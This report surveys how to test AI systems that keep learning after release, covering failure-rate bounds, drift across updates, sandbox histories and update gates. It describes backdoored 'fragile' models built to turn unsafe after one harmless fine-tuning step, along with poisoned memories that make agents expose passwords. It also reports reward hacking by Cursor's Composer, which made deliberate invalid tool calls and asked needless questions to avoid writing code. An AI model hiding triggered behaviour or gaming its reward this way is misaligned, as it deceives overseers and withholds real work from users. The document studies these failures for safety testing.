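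The calculation also requires independent requests, but test collections often contain many rewordings of a few templates. A model that refuses one rewording will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, CodeBot's 3,000 prompts count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.19%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering statistically where it is substantial.

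A failure rate also depends on what testers count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds answers that fail to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish. The rate depends, too, on whether testers count prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad. The published figures therefore give a failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users would encounter.

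A single overall failure rate can also hide large differences in harm. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) describes an imaginary assistant that both rewrites a meeting note and acts on customers' accounts. A mistake in the note wastes a minute of the user's time, while a mistake on an account may be irreversible. A combined rate would make the assistant look safer simply because it handles many notes. Testers should therefore state a separate bound for each kind of serious failure.

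The 95% confidence level describes the testing method. If CodeBot's failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. This is different from a 95% probability that CodeBot is safe, which would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, stresses that the true rate can always exceed the certified limit and that the law has to allow for this. Its method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives very conservative bounds. For CodeBot's 3,000 prompts without a failure, the bound is 2.2%, about 22 times the exact one, so testers should also name the formula they used.

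Even a low failure rate can mean many failures when there are many requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a million malware requests would produce up to 1,000 working answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to deployments too large to test directly. Its forecasts rely on past queries being representative of future ones, which may hold for many kinds of risk. If the model keeps learning, the forecasts also rely on it continuing to behave as it did in the test.

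### How much survives an update

Engineers face a similar problem when they replace a system with one they believe is better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note that engineers have long relied on the old system's record when replacing mechanical equipment, but that this is harder to do with software. They propose a conservative Bayesian method, which combines the evidence with prior beliefs. A simpler bound doesn't depend on any belief about whether the new version is better.

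Send the same prompts to both versions and compare the outcomes. Some prompts that passed before will now fail, a change that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a negative flip. Others will go from failing to passing, which it calls a positive flip. Let N be the share of all prompts with negative flips, R the share with positive flips, and D = N + R the share whose outcome changed. Then:

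p(new) = p(old) + N − R ≤ p(old) + D

An update can raise a model's failure rate by at most the share of prompts whose outcome it changes, and the rate rises by that full amount when every change is for the worse. If CodeBot's failure rate was at most 0.1% at release and an update changes the outcome for 2% of prompts, the new upper bound is 2.1%, 21 times as high.

Measuring D requires comparing answers prompt by prompt, because average scores can hide it. If an update breaks 5% of answers and repairs another 5%, the average stays the same while D is 10%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five pairs of successive open models. The newer model in each pair was more accurate on average, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the older models gave 43 to 125 usable correct answers. The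 newer models got 10 to 17 of those wrong, at least 8% in every pair. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates of negative flips (correct answers that became wrong) above 60% in some cases, and more of them when the new model was only slightly better than the old.

These figures concern accuracy and come from whole new releases, so they don't indicate how many refusals a small update would change. They do show that an update can change a model's behaviour considerably while barely moving its average score.

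p(old) + D will often greatly overestimate the new failure rate. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) notes that some changed predictions are corrections and others replace one error with another. A tester who has graded both sets of answers can use N in place of D or, usually much better, calculate a new bound from the new version's failures alone. The drift bound is useful when nobody has graded the new answers. Software can easily find the prompts whose answers are identical in both versions. If the grader is consistent, those outcomes cannot have changed, so the share of answers that differ is an upper limit on D in the sample.

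D, the share of prompts whose outcome changes, is also an estimate. If 60 of 3,000 prompts change outcome, the observed share is 2%, but the 95% upper bound on D is about 2.5%. Adding the release test's 0.1% bound gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the later version's failure rate. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound has only 90% confidence.

When a system updates repeatedly, the added terms accumulate. An update every five hours for 30 days makes 144 updates. A prompt that passed at release and fails after the last update must have changed outcome at least once, so the share of such prompts cannot exceed the sum of the D's for all 144 updates. If each D is 0.1%, the sum is 14.4%, and CodeBot's bound rises from 0.1% at release to 14.5%.

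A D of 0.1% per update is about the lowest figure that 3,000 prompts can support, because even if none of them changes outcome, by the rule of three D could still be as high as 0.1%. Also, 144 separate statements, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong, are unlikely all to be right. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, testers would need about 8,000 prompts with unchanged outcomes at every update, or more than a million comparisons in the month. Chan also warns that a model tested repeatedly may adapt to the tests, especially if the results influence its training. The prompts would then no longer represent what users ask.

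The 14.4% is a worst case, reached only if every update breaks different prompts and repairs none. If changes go back and forth at random, many will cancel out, but steady pressure in one direction, such as CodeBot's users rewarding compliance, could bring the total closer to 14.4%. Testers can avoid adding up the changes from each update by comparing the latest version directly with the release baseline. If 2% of outcomes differ between those two versions, the bound is 2.1% (before allowing for sampling error), however many updates came between them.

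Calculations of this kind apply only to the prompts that were sampled. Testers may measure a D of zero and still miss CodeBot's new habit of backing down after an objection, or a saved note that only an unusual query retrieves.

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that takes little compute and shows which untested answers have changed. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, they used the new model's lack of confidence in its answer as a warning. When they already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly, the warning ranked a broken answer above an intact one 82–85% of the time. Without that knowledge, which is usually unavailable in deployment, the figure dropped to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Signals that compare the two models did better on some harder mathematics and programming tasks, but none worked everywhere. They also require access to the models'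 internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't give to outsiders.

Abbas and colleagues recommend that operators report drift after updates, along with cost and the amount of human review. Users would then at least know when an operator has not measured drift.

### Why questioning a model cannot certify its updates

The drift bound can only be calculated once the new version exists, and a system that updates every few minutes may serve many people before anyone measures D. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a release test which examines only a fixed model's inputs and outputs cannot show in advance that later updates to its weights will be harmless.

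Bakman and colleagues start from a list of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a question about making a bomb together with usable instructions. They call a model aligned if it produces none of the forbidden outputs, and robust to a set of training examples if it stays aligned after one training step on them, whatever the size of the step. They prove that a model can be aligned without being robust, and that even unlimited questioning cannot establish robustness. This holds for any list of forbidden pairs and any set of training examples, harmful or harmless, apart from some special cases, such as when the model already fits the examples perfectly and the step changes nothing.

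Models with different weights can give the same answers and still respond differently to training. Consider a model with two weights, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. The product of the weights is 1 in both models, so both return x for every input, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Each model now takes one training step on a single example, with input 1 and target 1.5. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is ½(f − 1.5)². Its gradient, the rate at which it changes as a weight changes, is (f − 1.5)·w₂ for w₁ and (f − 1.5)·w₁ for w₂, so each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other weight. The training step multiplies the gradient by a step size, here 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight. Since f is 1 in both models, f − 1.5 is −0.5.

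| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output for input 1, before | 1 | 1 |
| Change in w₁ | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Change in w₂ | +0.005 | +0.05 |
| Weights after (w₁, w₂) | 1.005, 1.005 | 10.0005, 0.15 |
| Output for input 1, after | about 1.010 | about 1.500 |

The same example barely changed model A's output but moved model B's all the way to the target. If outputs above 1.2 were forbidden, both models would pass any test before the step, and only model B would fail afterwards.

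This small case shows only that models that give identical answers can learn at different speeds, since the training example itself pulls the output towards the forbidden range. The theorem is stronger, but it requires a layer with at least two hidden units (internal values calculated between input and output). Two matrices of weights, W₁ and W₂, take the place of the two numbers. Multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix A and W₂ by the inverse of A leaves their product, and so every answer, unchanged, but it changes how the network responds to training. Bakman and colleagues show that, for a given step size, someone can choose A so that one training step on harmless examples moves the output for another input to any chosen value, including a forbidden one.

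They also prove that the number of forbidden outputs a model can hide this way may grow in proportion to its number of hidden units. In an experiment, they trained adapters of different sizes on Llama-3.2-3B to hide random sequences that would appear only after an update. The number of sequences an adapter could hide grew roughly in proportion to its size.

The theorem shows that a robust model can have a fragile twin. It does not establish how likely ordinary training is to produce that twin, and it does not rule out other kinds of evidence. Inspecting the weights reveals the difference between the two-weight models, but inspection would be far harder with billions of weights. Testers can also train a copy of the model and examine the result, which is the idea behind tests of whole trajectories.

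The theorem does not apply to a system that only stores notes, because the system's weights stay fixed. Testers can put any note into the context window and see how the answers change. In practice, though, they cannot try every combination of notes that the system might write.

### One harmless update in two language models

Bakman and colleagues then looked for the effect in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly three and seven billion weights. They compared each ordinary model with a fragile version that they had trained to behave well before an update and badly after it. Each update was a single training step on harmless data, either general instructions with answers (Alpaca or Dolly) or school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench's roughly 500 harmful requests, as judged by another model, Llama Guard.

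| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored almost ten points higher than the ordinary one. A customer choosing between them on their release scores would have picked the model that became almost completely unsafe after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. Updating the fragile models on Alpaca examples that had not been used to build them also reduced safe responses sharply, to 9.4% for Llama and 23.2% for Mistral.

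Other behaviour changed too. In another experiment, on honesty, a fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 54.9% to 6.2% after an Alpaca update because it had begun to give false answers. In a third experiment, both models recovered facts about fictional authors that they had appeared to forget.

An operator can't assume an update is safe because its data is unrelated to anything harmful. The mathematics problems in the GSM8K column set off little of the hidden behaviour, and they differ greatly from the general instructions used to build the fragile models. But the size of the training step also matters. Bakman and colleagues built other fragile models for a step ten times larger and had GPT-4o-mini rate their responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). After one such step on GSM8K, the average AdvBench rating rose from 1.03 to 4.85 for Llama and from 1.12 to 4.27 for Mistral.

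With a step ten times smaller than in the table, the attempt to hide the behaviour failed. Those models gave safe responses to only about half of the AdvBench requests before any update, so a normal release test would have caught them. When the hiding succeeded, further training on harmless data did not quickly restore safe responses. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama still responded safely only 18.5% of the time.

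Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises in normal training. They think milder forms might, such as misalignment that appears after many harmless updates. They concede that their fragile language models, unlike the twins in the proof, do not give exactly the same answers as the ordinary ones, so a sufficiently thorough test might expose them. They reply that someone building a fragile model could include any known benchmark in its training. That would not work against a private test. However, the fragile models in the table passed AdvBench without having trained on it.

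For now, the clearest danger is a dishonest supplier. A company might download an open model, test it carefully and then fine-tune it on its own harmless records. The fine-tuning would trigger whatever behavior the supplier had hidden in the model. Bakman and colleagues cite work by Gloaguen and colleagues on this kind of attack.

The ordinary models' results are good evidence that a normally trained model does not necessarily collapse after one small, harmless update. The ordinary Llama hardly changed on any of the three datasets. But a continual learner takes many steps, and this study's longer runs covered only the fragile Llama. In other experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened refusals. Both models are also small and date from before 2025.

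The ordinary Mistral, which nobody had trained to fail, was also less stable than it first appears. After a single step on GSM8K, its safe responses fell from 85.2% to 78.6%, so the outcome must have changed for at least 6.6% of the prompts, more than three times the 2% in the CodeBot example. With the larger step, Mistral broke down after an Alpaca update, and after a Dolly update its average harmfulness rating on AdvBench rose from 1.62 to 4.24. Automatic judges may score the output of a badly damaged model incorrectly.

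## Testing the learning process before release

To see how a model's weights might respond to later training, testers can let a copy learn and examine the result. Questioning the released model cannot show this. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many such tests before release in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a closed environment where copies of a system go through long, controlled histories. Testers would use it to find out which behaviours the system can develop and how often it develops them. They would also use the recorded histories to train a second model, called a forecaster, to predict how a particular deployed copy will change. The proposal includes no experiments, and nobody appears to have run the whole procedure yet, but several groups ran parts of it in 2026, mostly on agents that store notes.

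### Running the sandbox

Testers first choose the experiences the system will learn from. They can write a script, which lets them repeat a condition exactly or attack the system on purpose. They can have another language model play the users, so that a bad answer changes the next request. Or they can let the system pick its own tasks, as a deployed agent often does. They must also decide whether the feedback comes from a fixed rule, a simulated user or the system's own reflection on its work. For CodeBot, this decision could determine the result. If a rule marked every malware refusal as correct, the test would never show CodeBot gradually becoming more willing to write malware, which feedback from satisfied customers could cause.

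The copy then learns through every mechanism the product will have. Testers also need to let it learn for long enough. Zhao and colleagues tested their agents every 20 steps and saw attack success level off, but safety declined further in runs that went past 800 steps. A tester who stopped at the plateau would have missed the later decline.

The testers pause the learning at intervals and measure the copy's abilities and tendencies. Measuring usefulness alone would be misleading. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, learning skills made agents more useful in 15 of 21 combinations, but also more harmful on malicious tasks in 17.

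In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how to do this for stored memory. They gave office assistants streams of messages from an invented medical practice, an invented university registry and real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. They set a checkpoint every 200 messages. For each one, they reset the assistant, replayed the stream up to that point and froze the memory. They then gave the same 40 requests to a copy that could read its notes but not add to them, and to an assistant without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the assistant without memory had answered safely and the unsafe content could have come from the notes.

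The comparison with an assistant without memory matters because an assistant's inputs change as well as its memory. One Enron mailbox held 1,867 emails from the months before the company collapsed. As the emails grew more numerous and more sensitive, violations increased for assistants with and without memory. A tester who watched only the assistant with memory would have attributed the whole increase to its notes.

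With the requests held fixed, the rate of memory-induced violations usually rose as the memory grew. On the invented streams, it reached 30–50% for designs that search widely through old notes, and often stayed at 10–20% for a design that favours recent messages. These rates aren't estimates of how often failures happen in everyday use, because the 40 requests were drawn from those that had already caused violations in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

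Testers discard the read-only copy afterwards, so the system also doesn't learn from the tests. But test material can leak in other ways. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, drew their tests from episodes that never appeared in the learning stream and hid the results from the procedure that updates the agent. Developers can also leak the tests by adjusting the learning mechanism each time they see a bad score. A final set of tests that nobody has used for tuning guards against this, but not against the system recognising the sandbox and behaving differently there, a risk that Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge.

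Testers then repeat the whole history many times, because a single run mixes the effect of learning with chance. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software that updates after deployment, repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of the order of experience from chance. *SEABench* (2026) pairs each agent that has learned with one that has not. In 3,435 attempts each, the agents that had learned failed on safety 1,105 times and the others 833 times. In 514 cases only the agent that had learned failed, but in 242 only the other one did, and those cases alone would suggest that learning had made the agent safer.

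Averages can also hide a few very bad runs. Lin and colleagues taught agents a trading skill, gave them three unrelated lessons and tested the skill again. With one learning method, SkillOpt, agents lost 0.53 points more on average than agents that kept nothing. In the worst tenth of cases the extra loss was 5.2 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average. With the other eight methods, agents lost less than those that kept nothing, so accumulated experience can also make an agent steadier.

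The last step is to train the forecaster on examples from each run. In each example, the inputs are the system's state at one checkpoint and the experiences that followed, and the target is the behaviour measured later. The forecaster should give calibrated probabilities, so that outcomes with a forecast probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and it should flag when a system is becoming harder to predict.

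Existing forecasters have a narrower scope than the proposal requires. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context window. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains models to predict how consistent another model's answers would be on a rerun, using one record of that model's reasoning, but the model being predicted does not change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the retrieved notes and predicts a violation before the assistant answers. It caught 97% of violations at the medical practice and 98% at the registry, though its reported scores imply that roughly half its warnings were false. It predicts only the next answer, whereas the proposal needs forecasts over weeks or months.

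### An example with stored memory

Suppose CodeBot has fixed weights and a file of notes that it writes for itself and reads in every session. The figures in this example are illustrative. The testers run 100 copies for 1,000 sessions each, which is about six months of use at eight sessions per working day.

| Experience | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated developers doing ordinary work, some of whom object to refusals | 60 | Estimate how often normal use ends badly |
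| Simulated attackers trying to plant harmful notes | 20 | See how much effort a bad outcome takes |
| Practice tasks that CodeBot chooses itself | 20 | Look for abilities that users' requests don't bring out |

There are six checkpoints, one before the first session and one after every 200 sessions. At each, a read-only copy receives 300 malware requests (with an objection after every refusal), 50 tasks that involve exploiting known vulnerabilities, and 100 ordinary programming tasks. This adds 270,000 test conversations to the 100,000 learning sessions. CodeBot's original release test used 3,000 conversations.

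Before the first run, the testers write down what counts as a bad outcome. A run is bad if, at any of the five later checkpoints, CodeBot fulfils at least five of the 300 malware requests or solves at least 20 of the 50 exploitation tasks. They record any loss of ordinary programming skill separately, as a product fault.

The threshold is five failures because a few can occur by chance. Suppose the notes have no effect and CodeBot's failure rate stays at 0.1%. Five or more failures would then occur at about one checkpoint in 65,000, so the 300 later checks on ordinary runs would together have a 0.5% chance of producing any false alarm. If a single failure were enough to count a run as bad, about a quarter of the checks would produce a false alarm. If the notes raised the failure rate to 3%, each check would detect the increase about 95% of the time. These figures treat the 300 requests as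 independent.

If none of the 60 ordinary runs ends badly, the rule of three applies to the runs, and the testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of such histories lead to a bad outcome. The 18,000 malware requests at the last checkpoint don't tighten this limit, because they cover only 60 sets of notes. Among 10,000 customers, up to 490 could end up with a bad CodeBot. Two bad runs would raise the limit to about 10%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995 runs with no bad outcome. The testers should report the attacked runs separately, since nobody knows what share of customers will be attackers.

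If the tests find no bad outcomes, the forecaster also has none to learn from. The testers could train it to predict how many malware requests the model fulfills and include the attacked runs in its training data, but it would then learn about danger mainly from histories unlike those of most customers.

### Synthetic memories

Running 1,000 sessions per copy is slow and expensive, so testers may prefer to write six months of notes themselves and load them into the system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Alex Mallen's concern that a synthetic memory can be as large as a real one, but that it is much harder to reproduce how an event leads to a note, the note to a decision, and the decision to the next event. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that benchmarks that supply a history and ask questions about it usually test whether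 a system can use a record, and cannot show that it learned anything during the test.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the order of messages affects violations by shuffling the messages before the assistants stored them. Violations still rose over time, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. But in a design that arranges its notes in a tree, full shuffling substantially lowered the violation rate.

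The experimenters also loaded invented notes into agents that work on a user's computer. Each agent had a saved procedure that would expose passwords, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless developer work. Agents exposed the passwords more often as the amount of this material in memory increased, in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 exposed them in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on another. No agent flagged the problem. Testing agents with an entirely invented memory can therefore reveal a real weakness.

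However, the office streams were fixed in advance, so an assistant's answers could not change later messages. The experiments show what agents do with certain notes, but provide little evidence of how often agents would write such notes in real use. A bad result with a synthetic memory is good reason to delay a release, but a clean result needs support from runs in which the system writes its own notes, perhaps starting from a synthetic memory and continuing for a few hundred simulated sessions.

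### Searching for the highest reachable ability

When testing for tendencies, testers mostly want to know how normal use changes the system, but when testing for a dangerous ability, they want to know how much of it a determined user could teach the system. They should therefore give the system good teaching material, ample time and several ways to learn. CodeBot's 60 ordinary runs would probably underestimate what such a user could teach it.

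A system may learn less through its own learning mechanism than it could. Lin and colleagues found that agents often produced candidate notes or skills that would have brought large gains, then failed to choose them. Testers should therefore score the rejected candidates too, since a later version of the selection procedure might accept them. Testers should also try simpler ways of learning, because Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that systems built to manage memory did worse than models that kept their past experience in the context window.

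Testers can also mistake the effect of hints for learning. In *AhaBench* (2026), which keeps a later test fixed and varies the experience before it, every model lost much of its gain once hints were withdrawn. The score without hints shows what the system has retained. The score with hints may matter more for misuse, because an expert attacker can supply hints too. In both cases, the best score found is only a lower bound on what the system could reach, so the release limit should leave a margin above it.

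### Replaying real conversations

Simulated users may behave unlike real ones. OpenAI reduces this problem by replaying real conversations, though so far only to test fixed models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take de-identified conversations from the previous model's traffic and cut each one off after a user's message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, while graders count the known kinds. The rate of bad replies is the forecast of how often the candidate will misbehave in use. After release, the same graders check that forecast against real traffic.

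OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers four releases in the GPT-5 series, about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts that OpenAI had been using predicted it in 7. When misaligned actions such as lying about tools were included, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 15 or 6.7.

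However, Williams and colleagues found that their method had no overall advantage over simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption scored worse in 11 of the 20 categories and better in nine. Their method's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

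OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team committed to them in advance. According to the paper, the team registered forecasts before the March release, then replaced them in April after improving the method. The final forecasts therefore came after the release, but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the method look worse.

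To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could reduce the errors considerably. Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. A language model can simulate the tools, and when it had access to the original record, the matching code and past tool responses, it produced runs that another model could hardly distinguish from real ones.

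Realism also makes the tests harder for the model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Past traffic may also differ from what people ask a more capable model. Only the developer has that traffic, and using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

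To cover a system that learns, OpenAI would have to replay each user's whole history in order and let the candidate write its own notes along the way. Once the candidate answered differently from the old model, the user's next recorded message would be a response to something the candidate had never said. Replaying a single reply avoids this mismatch, but it would occur constantly over 1,000 sessions. OpenAI would then have to simulate the users, perhaps modelling them on the recorded ones. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their models did not learn between conversations, so the result may not apply to models that do.

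To check such forecasts, testers would have to follow deployed copies for months and compare them with a frozen copy receiving the same traffic. Even for fixed models, the typical variation in misbehaviour within one deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the system prompts.

### Small differences and several end states

The forecaster relies on similar histories leading to similar behaviour, which may not happen in a chaotic system. In such a system, if two copies of a model start a small distance d₀ apart, the distance between them after t sessions is roughly d₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the gap between two copies' refusal rates doubles every 50 sessions. A gap of 0.1 percentage points would grow to 10 points in about 330 sessions. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would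 extend a reliable forecast by only about 500 sessions.

Small differences between runs of a language model can grow within a single answer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that two nearly identical runs stayed close until their tokens differed, then separated quickly. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) traces such differences to rounding errors that grow as they pass through the network. But two differently worded answers may both be refusals, so neither result is much evidence about behaviour over months.

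The results of longer experiments look more predictable. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rate fell by 15–20 points in the first 200 steps of self-training and settled around 70–75% by step 500. A forecaster trained on two of the families might have predicted the third fairly well. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent is a counterexample because its behaviour changed suddenly after one refund received a high rating.

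The other obstacle is that a system may have several end states, which mathematicians call attractors. A Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns, settles on whichever stored pattern is nearest to its starting point, so testers who watch it settle on one pattern learn nothing about the others. Notes could also lead a system to different end states. If CodeBot records early on that a team dislikes warnings, it gives fewer of them, the team praises the answers, and CodeBot writes more notes of the same kind. A copy whose first user valued caution could settle into the opposite habit. User feedback can make such states harder to leave, though chance variation may sometimes move a system out of one.

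A sandbox test that finds no problems cannot rule out either one. If 1% of ordinary histories lead to a bad end state, there is a 55% chance that none of CodeBot's 60 ordinary runs would reach it, yet about 100 of 10,000 customers would. More runs would make a miss less likely, but only for histories like the simulated ones and only up to session 1,000. An attacker can also look for the histories that ordinary users almost never produce. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one run can reveal another end state, whereas ruling out further ones requires knowing every state the system could enter. Chaos is likewise easier to demonstrate than to rule out. They say that a single pair of diverging runs can demonstrate it, but testers would first have to show that the random choice of words had not caused the divergence.

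### Designs that are easier to test

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning mechanisms that avoid these obstacles. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies closer together whenever they have the same experience. If each update multiplies the gap between them by at most 0.99, less than 1% of it remains after 500 updates. Copies with the same experiences therefore cannot settle into different end states. However, the effect of any old experience fades at the same rate. A fully contractive CodeBot would largely forget a rule a customer gave it 500 updates ago, so a developer might use contraction for general tendencies and store important facts separately.

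Gated adaptation limits how much experience a system can accumulate, to keep it within the period for which forecasts are reliable. If forecasts for CodeBot held for 400 sessions, it could archive its notes at that point and start again, although users would lose the benefit of the older notes. The best evidence for this approach is indirect. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment, the short-term memory stayed roughly level while the wider-ranging designs got worse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will remain informative for systems whose learning is limited and stored as text.

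A circuit-breaker would pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system, but the forecaster this requires does not yet exist. Developers could also change what drives the system to explore. A system driven by curiosity reaches states that testers would otherwise miss, but it becomes more sensitive to small differences. A system driven to avoid surprise is steadier but may settle into a state that is hard to leave.

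Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that perhaps no general-purpose learner can avoid both obstacles, and they reply that only experiments can settle the question. That is a reason to start testing, but it doesn't justify releasing such a system in the meantime.

Critics could also ask why testers don't examine the system after every update, as researchers do with narrower learning systems. The reply is that a general-purpose system has too many tasks to test, and that there are many more versions to test when each copy learns privately. That reply is convincing for a million personal assistants, but much less so for one shared model that updates once a day, where testing each update may be feasible.

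Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep output filters but disagree that these are enough, because they expect filters to miss new abilities or detect them too late. For example, filters could miss CodeBot's growing skill at exploiting vulnerabilities, since each answer might look like legitimate security work.

They have a weaker reply to the objection that developers already fine-tune and attack models before release to see what the models could become. They say existing tests ignore the particular experiences that a deployment will bring, but this is partly a difference of degree. Shao and colleagues' self-training runs, with a safety test every ten steps, already resembled a small sandbox. They also reject the objection that sandboxes are pointless because users can already build untested agents. Those agents learn too, so the same methods would help examine them.

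Cost may be a greater barrier than any of these arguments. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that companies may audit a model without simulating its deployment at all and hope the results carry over to the deployed model. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are voluntary and that market pressure and concern for reputation will persuade only some developers to follow them.

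## Checking each update before users receive it

A developer who updates one shared model can test every new version before releasing it. The set of tests that each update must pass is called an update gate. The company behind the code editor Cursor has published an unusually detailed account of how it trains, tests and releases new model versions several times a day. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November. The practices described here date from 2025 and early 2026, when the editor was still called Cursor.

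### How Cursor turns responses into new weights

Cursor has used this method on two models. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands on request.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains Tab's reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

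The training method requires that the actions it scores come from the model it is adjusting. Once the weights change, the old data no longer meet this requirement, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. For its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Most of the improvement, then, came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

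*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates its Composer model in a cycle of about five hours. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites, checks for significant regressions (things the model now does worse), and releases it if the results are good.

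Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published its own figures for both models without sample sizes or margins of error.

### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

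Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. When Composer was likely to fail a task, it could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call, and it learned to do this deliberately. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. The post doesn't explain how Cursor noticed the problem.

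In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage excessive questions, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor caught the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

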